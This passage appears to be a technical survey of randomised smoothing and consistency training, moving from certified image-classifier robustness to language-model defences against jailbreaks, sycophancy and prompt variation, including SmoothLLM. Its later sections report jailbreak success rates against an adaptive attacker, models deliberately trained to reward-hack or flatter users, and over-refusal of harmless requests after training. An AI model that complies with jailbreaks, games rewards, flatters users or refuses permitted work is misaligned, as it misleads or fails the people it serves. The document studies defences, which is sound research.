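Training with random noise gave Goodfellow and colleagues' network almost no protection against attacks, because the network had to withstand chosen perturbations by itself. In randomised smoothing, the network only has to classify randomly noised inputs correctly, and averaging its outputs over the noise protects against chosen perturbations. Cohen and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers this way. Their classifier with σ = 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. The one with σ = 1 had 12% certified accuracy at a radius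 of 3, but only 44% clean accuracy.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that the certified radius first rises with the noise level σ and then falls, as more noisy copies fall outside a narrow decision region. Suppose a class occupies an interval of width 2 and the input is at its centre, 1 away from each edge. At σ = 0.1, the sampling limit of 3.8σ restricts the radius to 0.38. The radius computed from exact vote shares is 0.85 at σ = 0.5 and 0.48 at σ = 1. At σ = 1.5, most copies fall outside the interval and the class loses its majority.

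### Consistency regularisation

To certify a radius ε in the two-class formula, the correct class needs a vote share of at least Φ(ε/σ). At σ = 0.5, that is 84% for a radius of 0.5 and 97.7% for a radius of 1. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, reasoned that if the base model gave the same output on every noisy copy, its vote would be unanimous and would meet every such threshold. Let F(x + δ) be the output distribution on one noisy copy and F̂(x) the average over all copies. Their loss is the average over δ of

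−log F_y(x + δ) + λ × ( −Σₖ F̂ₖ(x) log Fₖ(x + δ) )

The fit term rewards the correct label y on noisy copies, and the penalty is the cross-entropy between the average output and each individual one. It splits into two parts:

penalty = KL( F̂(x) ‖ F(x + δ) ) + H( F̂(x) )

The KL divergence term pulls the outputs together, and the entropy term H makes their average more peaked, whereas a confidence penalty makes outputs less peaked. Suppose two noisy copies have outputs of 90/10 and 50/50. Their average is 70/30, the mean divergence is 0.12 and the entropy is 0.61. If both outputs moved to 70/30, the divergence would fall to zero but the entropy would stay at 0.61. If both moved to 95/5, the entropy would fall to 0.20.

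The entropy term mattered because, without it, a large λ often pushed the outputs close to uniform. Jeong and Shin saw this when they used the KL divergence alone or a squared difference between two outputs, though both still improved certified accuracy. Their full penalty can also be too strong. On MNIST with λ = 40, the smoothed classifier often had the largest radius that sampling allows on every input, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

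The penalty needs only two noisy copies per image and no search for harmful perturbations. Training took about twice as long as with noise alone, and less than half as long as with SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that applies adversarial training to an approximation of the smoothed classifier.

Stability training, an older method, penalises differences between the network's outputs on a clean image and a noisy copy, and fits the label on the clean image. In Jeong and Shin's tests, it did no better overall than training with noise alone. They attribute this to requiring the network to perform well on both clean and noisy images, although the smoothed classifier uses only noisy ones.

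### SmoothMix

A nearby region where the smoothed classifier confidently gives the wrong answer can also shorten the certified radius. In *SmoothMix*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) found such regions by attacking a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.5. On clean images, the correct class received 66.4% of the votes on average. On images attacked at an ℓ2 radius of 5, the leading wrong class received 82.0%. They argue that these regions take up space that the correct class could occupy, even though the attacked images often contain little evidence for the wrong class.

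SmoothMix reduces the confidence along the path to such an image in three steps.

1. Starting from x, take several gradient steps that lower the average probability of the correct class over a few noisy copies. The search has no fixed radius, so the final image x̃ can lie well inside another class's region.
2. Draw a mixing ratio t between 0 and ½, and combine the images and their targets, where u is the uniform distribution:

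   x_mix = (1 − t)x + t x̃

   y_mix = (1 − t)F̂(x) + t u

3. Add η times the cross-entropy between y_mix and the output on noisy copies of x_mix to the ordinary noise-training loss.

If there are ten classes, the average output for "panda" is 90% and t = 0.4, the target for "panda" is 58%. SmoothMix is therefore a flattening method, but it flattens the output mainly away from the training image, where a competing class would otherwise have the highest output. In an optional version, the fit term uses the image after the first attack step instead of the clean image.

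The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, all using ResNet-110 and σ = 0.5. The SmoothMix rows come from Jeong and colleagues, and the others from Jeong and Shin. The last column gives the average certified radius (ACR), where a misclassified image has a radius of zero.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% | 0.525 |
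| Stability training | 60.6% | 41.4% | 23.9% | 9.6% | 0.521 |
| SmoothAdv, tuned for ACR | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% | 0.717 |
| Consistency, λ = 10 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 22.8% | 0.725 |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% | 0.737 |
| SmoothMix | 65.0% | 49.2% | 34.5% | 23.5% | 0.715 |
| SmoothMix with attack step | 61.8% | 49.5% | 37.2% | 25.7% | 0.737 |

With λ = 10, consistency regularisation raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by 14 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than 1. Jeong and colleagues reported that SmoothMix improved the best ACR from 0.720 to 0.737, but consistency regularisation with λ = 20 had already reached 0.737, and their comparison used a weaker setting. SmoothMix has a clearer advantage on MNIST. At σ = 1 and a radius of 2.5, it certified 28.9% of digits with η = 5, compared with 20.3% for consistency regularisation and 10.9%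 for noise alone. Its clean accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 96.3% for noise alone.

Jeong and Shin tested 500 ImageNet images at σ = 1. Consistency regularisation raised certified accuracy at a radius of 2 from 19% to 25%, close to SmoothAdv's 27%, but lowered clean accuracy from 44% to 41%.

### Does average certified radius measure robustness?

Researchers have often ranked these training methods by ACR. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" on a test set with ten equally common classes is right on 10% of the images. Its votes are always unanimous, so each correct image gets the maximum radius of 3.8σ. Its ACR is therefore 0.38σ, which at σ = 2 is 0.76, higher than any value in the table.

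Progress on easy images also raises ACR far more than progress on hard ones, because Φ⁻¹ becomes very steep near 1. At σ = 0.5, raising an easy image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.38 to its two-class radius. Raising a hard image's share from 50% to 60% adds only 0.13, and raising it from 30% to 40% adds nothing. Using 100,000 noisy copies instead of 10,000 also raises the maximum radius from 3.2σ to 3.8σ, which mainly benefits methods that produce nearly unanimous votes.

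Sun and colleagues found that existing training methods raised ACR but consistently made models less robust on hard images. They then reached the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 with strategies that included discarding hard training images. In a milder example from the table, raising λ from 10 to 20 increased the ACR, but accuracy fell by 5.8 percentage points and the classifier certified fewer images at a radius of 0.5.

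Jeong and colleagues had earlier defended ACR by arguing that it falls when clean accuracy does, because it gives misclassified images a radius of zero. They also acknowledged that newly correct images often add little to the average because their radii are close to zero, which supports the later criticism. Sun and colleagues propose reporting the whole distribution of p_A over the test set. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) compares certified accuracy at each radius, while *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) does the same and also reports ACR. Certified accuracy at several radii is safer for comparisons, since it would immediately show the "cat" classifier's 10% accuracy.

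### What a Lipschitz base model adds

The worst-case base model in the proof jumps from one answer to the other at a plane. If the base model outputs probabilities with a known Lipschitz constant L, no such jump is possible, because going from 1 to 0 takes a distance of at least 1/L. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, used this to bound the Lipschitz constant of each averaged probability by

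L × ( 2Φ( 1/(2Lσ) ) − 1 )

Averaging alone gives a bound of 1/(σ√(2π)), and the base model alone gives L. When these two are equal, the combined bound is 21% lower than either, so the certified radius is about 26% larger.

They tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 5. At a radius of 0.25, the network's own constant certified 27.2% of images, smoothing alone certified 28.2%, and the combined bound certified 39.1%. All three calculations used a certificate proportional to the margin, as for Lipschitz networks, so the 28.2% for smoothing alone doesn't show what the stronger formula of Cohen and colleagues would certify.

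A small Lipschitz constant also reduces the sampling error. The variance of an output h over the noise satisfies

Var[ h(x + δ) ] ≤ σ²L²

With σ = 0.5 and L = 0.2, the variance is at most 0.01, whereas a yes-or-no vote near 50% has a variance of 0.25. To benefit from the lower variance, Delattre and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead of counting votes, and used a confidence bound that depends on the measured variance. With 10,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, the margin of error is about 2.1 percentage points at a variance of 0.25 and 0.6 points at 0.01.

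Softer outputs also shrink the top class's lead over the others, so the method uses a preliminary sample to choose, for each image, between votes and softer outputs at various temperatures. Without retraining, it raised an existing classifier's certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 29.9% to 32.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.6% to 53.9% on ImageNet. For comparison, the largest LipNeXt certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at that radius, though its certificates don't depend on sampling.

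In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) asked why smoothed classifiers withstand larger attacks than their certificates guarantee. They estimated local Lipschitz constants by gradient ascent and found that training with noise lowered them. For a ResNet-110, the estimate fell from 235 without noise to 19 after training at σ = 0.5. Using such estimates in the radius formula brought the results closer to the accuracy measured under PGD attacks, especially for images where no class scored clearly highest.

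The adjusted radii are not certificates, because gradient ascent can miss the steepest point. The product over the ResNet-110's layers is a valid upper bound, but it was still about 10 billion. For LiResNet, a Lipschitz network, the product was 6 and the estimate 4.8, so such a guarantee is more realistic for networks of this type. The gap may also be smaller than the one measured. Delattre and colleagues note that a stronger attack, aimed directly at the smoothed classifier, would probably have found lower robustness.

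The 2025 paper also improves the statistics without any Lipschitz assumption. A separate upper bound on p_B makes it possible to certify images whose top class has less than half the votes, but a valid calculation must then divide the permitted 0.1% error among all the classes. For ImageNet, that would mean a thousand very cautious bounds. Delattre and colleagues instead group the unlikely classes together, which typically leaves three to five bounds. Their method performed well at both small and large radii, whereas each older method performed poorly at one or the other.

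### Denoisers

Developers can also use denoised smoothing, which avoids retraining the classifier. A denoiser cleans each noisy copy of the input, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The certificate still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base model. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, work well as denoisers. The existing classifier that Delattre and colleagues improved used one.

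Hedayatnia and colleagues show that a denoised image differs from the original by σ times the error in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. As σ grows, the classifier therefore receives images increasingly unlike its training data. To address this, they adjust the noise by one gradient step to raise the classifier's loss, denoise the resulting image and train the classifier on it. Compared with training on randomly noised and denoised images, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 42.8% to 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 59% to 64% on ImageNet. The ImageNet test used only 100 images, so each ImageNet figure has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points.

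Lin and colleagues report much higher certified accuracy without noise training or a denoiser. They run the base model once, approximate it as linear around the image, and replace the votes with samples from a simple probability distribution fitted to that approximation. At σ = 0.5, their method gives 85.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of zero and 75.2% at a radius of 1.

These figures can't be valid certificates for the smoothed classifier. When Lin and colleagues counted real votes from a network trained without noise, the correct class had a provable majority on only 8.4% of images. The fitted distribution therefore gave the correct class a majority on many images where 100,000 real votes did not. The confidence bound accounts for the error from sampling the approximation, but not for how far the approximation is from the real vote distribution.

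### Choosing the noise level for each image

A fixed σ suits some images better than others. In tests by Sun and colleagues, one denoised CIFAR-10 classifier had 86.6% clean accuracy at σ = 0.25 but certified no images at a radius of 1. At σ = 1, it certified 4.9% of images at a radius of 2, but its clean accuracy fell to 48.0%.

Choosing σ separately for each image creates a new weakness, because an attacker might change the choice. Sun and colleagues proved that the certificate remains valid if σ stays constant throughout the certified region. They ensure this with a second smoothed classifier, which predicts the best σ and has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their error probabilities add. To make the σ-predictor's choices agree across noisy copies of an image, they train it with Jeong and Shin's consistency penalty, weighting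 the KL and entropy parts separately.

The table compares this dual method with Multiscale, an earlier way of adapting the noise, and with a single noise level. Only the dual method and Multiscale include fine-tuning.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual smoothing | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 5.3% |
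| Single level, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |

Dual smoothing beat Multiscale at every certified radius shown, but a single fixed noise level of σ = 0.5 did better than both up to a radius of 1.25. Dual smoothing improves on the fixed level only at larger radii, which σ = 0.5 can't certify with 10,000 samples. On ImageNet, at a radius of 1, dual smoothing certified 48.0% of images, Multiscale 41.0% and the fixed level 52.4%. At a radius of 2, Multiscale certified 25.2% and dual smoothing 17.0%.

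### Other norms

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball, and the guarantee is much weaker when the attacker's perturbation is limited in ℓ∞ norm instead. A perturbation that changes each of d values by ε has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires R = 1.74. At a radius of 1.75, the consistency-regularised classifier with λ = 20 certified 21.0% of images. For ImageNet, even an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 requires R = 6.1, but the maximum R with 100,000 samples at σ = 1 is 3.8.

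The shape of the guarantee depends on the noise distribution. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes asymmetric noise that certifies a larger distance in some input directions than in others, and several negative results on what smoothing can achieve. For the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, uniform noise has done better than Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, established methods with noise training certified 59.4% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 1 using uniform noise, and at most 38.8% using Laplace noise.

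## Smoothing the outputs of language models

Every regulariser and certificate described so far relies on a distance between inputs, such as the ℓ2 length of a change to an image. No such distance between prompts reliably tracks their meaning, so developers of language models have to choose which prompts to treat as similar before they can train a model to give similar outputs for them. Recent methods make models much harder to mislead with irrelevant additions to a prompt, but the same kind of training can also strengthen a model's faults.

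### When two texts are close

A language model represents each token of its input, a word or part of a word, by an embedding. An attacker either replaces a token or leaves it alone, so text has no equivalent of brightening a pixel by 1/255. The number of edits is also a poor measure of closeness, because inserting "not" into an instruction reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning.

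Researchers either shift the embeddings slightly, which allows a gradient search but produces inputs that nobody could type, or pair real texts that call for the same answer, such as a question and its rewording. The second method uses a list of chosen rewordings instead of a perturbation radius.

The output changes too. A classifier assigns probabilities to a few classes, whereas a language model assigns one to every possible response y, token by token:

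P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The KL divergence between the responses to two prompts is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over responses to the first prompt, so small differences add up. If each of 500 tokens contributes 0.001, the total is 0.5, and Pinsker's inequality allows the probability of a harmful response to differ by up to 50 percentage points. Averaging over tokens can also hide a single important change. A divergence of 0.5 at the token that determines whether the model refuses or complies, with none elsewhere, gives the same average.

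### SMART: worst-case shifts in the embedding

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, brought the KL penalties of virtual adversarial training and TRADES to language models. They fine-tuned models such as BERT, which had already learned from large amounts of text, on smaller labelled tasks. With x as the embeddings of the input, f(x) as the output distribution and x̃ as the shifted embeddings, their loss is

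average of Loss(f(x), y) + λ × average of [ max over ‖x̃ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f(x̃) ‖ f(x) ) + KL( f(x) ‖ f(x̃) ) ]

The penalty stays the same if the two outputs are swapped, so neither serves as the reference. The search takes a single projected gradient step from a random start. Jiang and colleagues set ε to 0.00001, far smaller than the gap between the embeddings of different words. The penalty therefore smooths the model's output around each sentence, but the search never reaches a different sentence.

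SMART's second component penalises changes in the model's outputs from one training update to the next. The table shows BERT's accuracy on two tasks in which it must predict whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training | MNLI (393,000 examples) | RTE (2,500 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5% | 63.5% |
| SMART | 85.6% | 71.2% |
| SMART without the smoothness penalty | 84.8% | 70.8% |
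| SMART without the second component | 85.4% | 71.2% |

The smoothness penalty produces most of the gain on MNLI. On RTE, either component alone gives almost the full improvement, so that improvement is not specific to smoothing.

Jiang and colleagues tested robustness on ANLI, a set of questions that people had written to fool language models. SMART raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, from 51.9% to 57.1%. Because the questions were written before the SMART model existed, the test measures performance on hard examples, not resistance to attacks on that particular model.

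### Three ways to train on pairs of prompts

Consistency training uses pairs of real prompts. The clean prompt contains only the request, and the wrapped prompt adds text that should not affect the answer. Researchers have mainly applied the method to sycophancy, where a model adopts a user's stated opinion even when that opinion is wrong, and to jailbreaks, where text around a harmful request gets a safety-trained model to comply. In both cases the model usually behaves better on the clean prompt, so training pulls its response to the wrapped prompt towards its response to the clean one.

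Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two such losses. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, works on output tokens. The initial model writes a response y to the clean prompt, and training then minimises

−Σₜ log p( yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

If y is sampled at random from the initial model given the clean input, the average of this loss equals KL(initial model on clean input ‖ current model on wrapped input) plus a constant.

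Activation consistency training (ACT) compares the model's internal activations h instead:

average over layers and tokens of ‖ h(wrapped) − h₀(clean) ‖²

where h₀ comes from the initial model and stays fixed. The two prompts have different lengths, so ACT compares only the tokens at the end that they share. Training on all token positions had made the models unstable.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, compare token probabilities on responses that the model writes during training. The current model responds to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy of the initial model scores the same response as if it had followed the clean prompt. For each token, the penalty is

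log p( yₜ | wrapped, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ ) − log p₀( yₜ | clean, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

Its average over responses is the KL divergence with BCT's arguments reversed. Suppose the initial model refuses the clean request 99.9% of the time but complies with the wrapped one 60% of the time. If refusing and complying are the only two options, BCT's divergence is 0.91 and the on-policy divergence is 3.47. The on-policy divergence is larger because it heavily penalises responses that the reference would almost never give.

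### Fewer jailbreaks, more refusals

Irpan and colleagues trained four of Google's open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025. For jailbreaks, they kept only pairs in which the model refused the clean request and answered the wrapped one, leaving 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. The table gives results for Gemini. DPO, a standard method for training on preferences, here trains the model to prefer the response to the clean prompt over its existing response to the wrapped prompt.

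| Training | Jailbreak success, ClearHarm | Jailbreak success, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

BCT stopped most jailbreaks but made the model refuse many harmless requests. Those requests were written to resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rate in ordinary use would be lower. The training also included no harmless examples, which developers normally add to prevent excessive refusals. The tests included some types of jailbreak absent from training, but no attacker adapted their jailbreaks to the trained model.

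The effect on sycophancy was smaller. Gemini resisted a user's wrong suggestion in 86.0% of multiple-choice questions before training, 89.2% after BCT and 86.7% after ACT. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 89.1% after BCT and 87.8% after ACT. Gemma 3 27B had more room to improve. Its rate of resisting wrong suggestions rose from 67.8% to about 80% with either method, and its accuracy on ordinary questions rose slightly.

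Copying activations into a model reduced sycophancy more than training the model to match them. When Irpan and colleagues copied all the clean-prompt activations into Gemma 2 2B as it processed the wrapped prompt, the model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Training with ACT raised the rate to only 64%. ACT and BCT also change a model in different ways. BCT made Gemma 3 4B's answers more consistent but moved its activations for the two prompts further apart.

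### Training on the model's own responses

Han and colleagues compared their on-policy method with BCT on open models. For sycophancy, they used 14,222 pairs of multiple-choice prompts. On average, models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. Some of those choices are mistakes a model would make anyway. Subtracting the rate on clean prompts leaves an effect of 5.6 to 13.3 percentage points before training and 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points after on-policy training.

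For jailbreaks, they trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on others. They used both fixed jailbreaks and an adaptive attacker, a second language model trained with reinforcement learning against each defended model. For each request, the attacker had eight sessions of five attempts. The table also shows accuracy on GPQA (graduate-level science), MATH-500 (mathematics) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

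| Model | Training | Success, fixed attacks | Success, adaptive attacker | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 31.6% | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | BCT | 0% | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| | On-policy | 0% | 0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 37.8% | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| | BCT | 4.1% | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| | On-policy | 0% | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
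| gpt-oss-20b | None | 36.2% | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| | BCT | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | On-policy | 1.1% | 0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The two methods scored almost the same against the fixed attacks, but the stronger, adaptive attacker showed a difference between them on both Qwen models. Weaker tests hid differences in image classifiers too. The perfect score of gpt-oss-20b after BCT is little evidence of useful robustness, because the model could no longer do mathematics or follow instructions. Its output had become stable but useless, as happens to an image classifier when λ is very large.

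On-policy training preserved more capability overall than BCT, but Qwen3-8B still lost about 20 points on both GPQA and MATH-500. The comparison is imperfect because Han and colleagues trained the BCT jailbreak models with a learning rate ten times higher, which could explain part of the capability loss in those models. With 83 test requests, a measured success rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

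### Templates, tools and segments

Prompts also vary in harmless ways, and penalising output distributions is not always the best way to handle this variation. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) fine-tuned four models on 48 datasets, using several human-written prompt templates for each task, and tested them on 11 datasets of new tasks. The best template differed from example to example. Averaging each template's scores over a whole dataset removed, on average, 54% of the gap between an example's best and worst templates, so he measured how much each example's score varied across templates.

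One of the methods, PPCL, penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between the outputs for different templates. It gave the best results on Llama3.1-8B, but on both Qwen models it produced more variation across templates than any other method and performed worse than training on a single template.

Shuffling all the templates into the training data, with no penalty, was usually better for accuracy. It raised the overlap between generated and correct answers by 1.4 to 4.1 points over single-template training. On the two small models, a method that merged the gradients gave the most stable results. Sadrieh found that different templates pulled 57% of the weights of Llama3.2-1B in conflicting directions. For each weight, his method keeps only the gradients that agree with the dominant direction. The method nearly halved the variation across templates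 on the small models, but lost its advantage on the two larger ones, which he trained using small added matrices called LoRA adapters.

According to Sadrieh, PPCL failed in these cases because consistency on the training tasks did not carry over to new ones. The penalty's weight may also have contributed, since he tuned it on only one of the four models.

Some harmless changes to a prompt should change the text of the response. A language model that acts as an agent calls tools, such as a weather service, by name. If a developer renames a tool, the correct call changes too, so penalising any difference between the responses before and after the renaming would be a mistake. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) instead match tools that do the same job and compare the probabilities of choosing each one. They give the tools neutral names such as "function_01", then create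 a second version of the tool list with new names, a different order and inferior copies of each tool. The KL penalty pulls the probabilities under the second version towards those under the first, which are held fixed during the update.

The table shows accuracy on the original tools and the average under three groups of changes that were absent from training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B: original | Qwen2.5-3B: changed | Qwen3.5-4B: original | Qwen3.5-4B: changed |
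|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.3% | 40.6% | 84.8% | 76.4% |
| Neutral names and varied tools | 74.0% | 54.2% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| The same with the KL penalty | 74.9% | 56.1% | 85.0% | 80.7% |

On Qwen2.5-3B, the full method added 15.5 points under changed tools, and the KL penalty contributed 1.9 of them. Each figure comes from one training run, so part of that small gain may be chance. In one test, removing the inferior copies from the full method lowered the score by 5.5 points, while removing the penalty lowered it by 1.9, so the choice of neighbouring inputs mattered more than the penalty on them.

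The effects were larger for a shopping agent with only two actions, "search" and "click". Renaming them "find" and "press" reduced its average reward from 78.9 to 5.5. After consistency training, it scored 76.0 with the new names. When the names "search" and "click" were swapped, the agent scored zero both before and after consistency training. Tajdini and colleagues therefore keep using the neutral names after training.

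A long response can also stay similar overall while one important fact changes. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), therefore splits each response into segments, usually at punctuation marks. The method matches the segments produced for a clean and a perturbed prompt, and penalises those whose meaning has moved furthest. Suppose nine segments of a summary drift by 0.01 and a tenth, which contains a medical dose, drifts by 0.5. The average drift is only 0.059, but the method concentrates on the segment with the dose. A second penalty limits the growth of the LoRA adapters. In tests on summarisation, the method made models more robust to typing errors, deletions, synonyms and paraphrases, and its gains transferred to new datasets better than those of earlier consistency methods.

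### When consistency strengthens a fault

None of these penalties checks whether the stable answer is right. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the model starts with a fault. They deliberately trained 108 models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, to show one of four kinds:

- reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored
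- emergent misalignment, where training on narrow harmful advice leads to broad misbehaviour
- reliance on misleading correlations in the data
- sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

They then applied seven consistency methods and measured each fault again. The table gives the results for ACT and BCT, with 20 runs for each combination.

| Fault | ACT: runs that improved | ACT: mean change in fault rate | BCT: runs that improved | BCT: mean change in fault rate |
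|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 100% | −55.2 points | 95% | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 95% | −17.2 points | 95% | −17.5 points |
| Misleading correlations | 30% | +9.5 points | 70% | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 10% | +18.8 points | 35% | +10.0 points |

The two methods that reduced sycophancy in Irpan and colleagues' experiments increased it here, although the increase with BCT was not statistically significant. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before training. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models whose answers to clean prompts were mostly sound, whereas these models were often sycophantic even on clean prompts. Training then carried that sycophancy over to the wrapped prompts.

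The other five methods, in which the model generates, selects or revises its own training answers, increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it. Training on the model's own answers without selection or revision lowered sycophancy by only 0.7 points, while a method in which the model revises its drafts raised it by 7.8 points. The added selection or revision therefore seems to cause the increase in these methods.

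The risk was greatest when consistency training was applied to base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. It raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses erratic faults and strengthens uniform ones. Their sycophantic models followed a set pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. When two models of different sizes generated training answers to the same prompts, their output distributions differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model's responses to varied prompts.

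### How far a trusted reference helps

The effect of consistency training depends on how the model already responds to clean prompts. With a fixed clean reference, perfect consistency training makes the rate of bad responses to wrapped prompts equal to the rate on clean ones. If a model complies with 1% of direct harmful requests and 68% of jailbreaks, training lowers the second rate to 1%. If it flatters users on 70% of clean prompts and 50% of wrapped ones, training raises the second rate to 70%. The penalty therefore preserves bad behaviour as readily as good behaviour, unless something else favours the good.

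Checking the reference before training removes much of this danger. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues did this by keeping only requests that the model refused when asked directly. Checking is harder when nobody knows the right answer. For two of their models, Han and colleagues kept all 14,222 sycophancy pairs, including questions that the models got wrong without pressure. Training made the answers more consistent but left accuracy on the clean questions essentially unchanged.

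Consistency scores can miss errors that a model makes under every template, because its results don't vary. Sadrieh therefore counts only questions that the model answers correctly under at least one template.

A developer can also take the reference answers from another model. In a test on reward hacking, Africa and Mani reduced the fault further by replacing up to half of the faulty model's training answers with answers from the model as it was before they introduced the fault. Answers from a much larger model made the result worse, so greater ability alone does not make a model a good reference. An outdated reference can also damage the model being trained. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist sycophancy with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, reduced its accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.3% to 66.4%.

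The reference can be better than the model's usual answer. In a third experiment, Han and colleagues added a relevant safety fact to the reference prompt, such as the choking risk of whole cherry tomatoes for toddlers. The models learned to mention such hazards without the reminder, including in subject areas absent from training. One of the three models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

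Someone still has to decide which additions to a prompt are irrelevant, however good the reference answer is. If a patient adds that they are allergic to penicillin, for example, the answer should change. The extra refusals after BCT show what can happen when a model learns to ignore too much. A reference answer chosen to correct one fault also doesn't protect against others. Africa and Mani found that average compliance with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

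### Which guarantees carry over

The training methods in this section do not certify robustness, because they reduce the average difference between outputs over chosen pairs of prompts and leave other rewordings unchecked. Lipschitz bounds are little help because ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Even a valid bound in the embedding space, or a certificate from Gaussian noise added there, would cover only texts whose embeddings lie within a certain radius of the original, and a faithful paraphrase can lie far outside it.

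Voting over noisy copies works for text if the noise consists of edits. Suppose a classifier labels a 100-word prompt as harmful or harmless by voting over many copies, each of which keeps 10 random words and blanks out the rest. An attacker who replaces two words can affect only the copies that kept at least one of them, about 19% of the total. If more than 69% of the copies vote "harmful", the attacker cannot change the decision. This guarantee requires no assumption about the classifier, but it covers a fixed number of replaced words, not every text with the same meaning. The classifier must also recognise harmful requests from a tenth of their words.

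SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses random edits to defend against jailbreaks. It targets attacks that append an optimised string of characters, or suffix, to a harmful request. The defence makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and collects the model's responses. It then checks whether each response complies with the harmful request and returns one that agrees with the majority.

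Its certificate assumes that the attack is fragile: changing any k or more characters of the suffix makes it fail. Let α be the probability that the random edits to one copy change at least k of those characters. For an odd number of copies, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ from t = (N+1)/2 to N of C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. Take a 200-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, and change 20 characters in each of 11 copies. On average, 10 of the changes fall in the suffix. If k = 5, α is 99.6% and the defence almost always succeeds. If k = 12, α is only 24% and the defence succeeds about 3% of the time.

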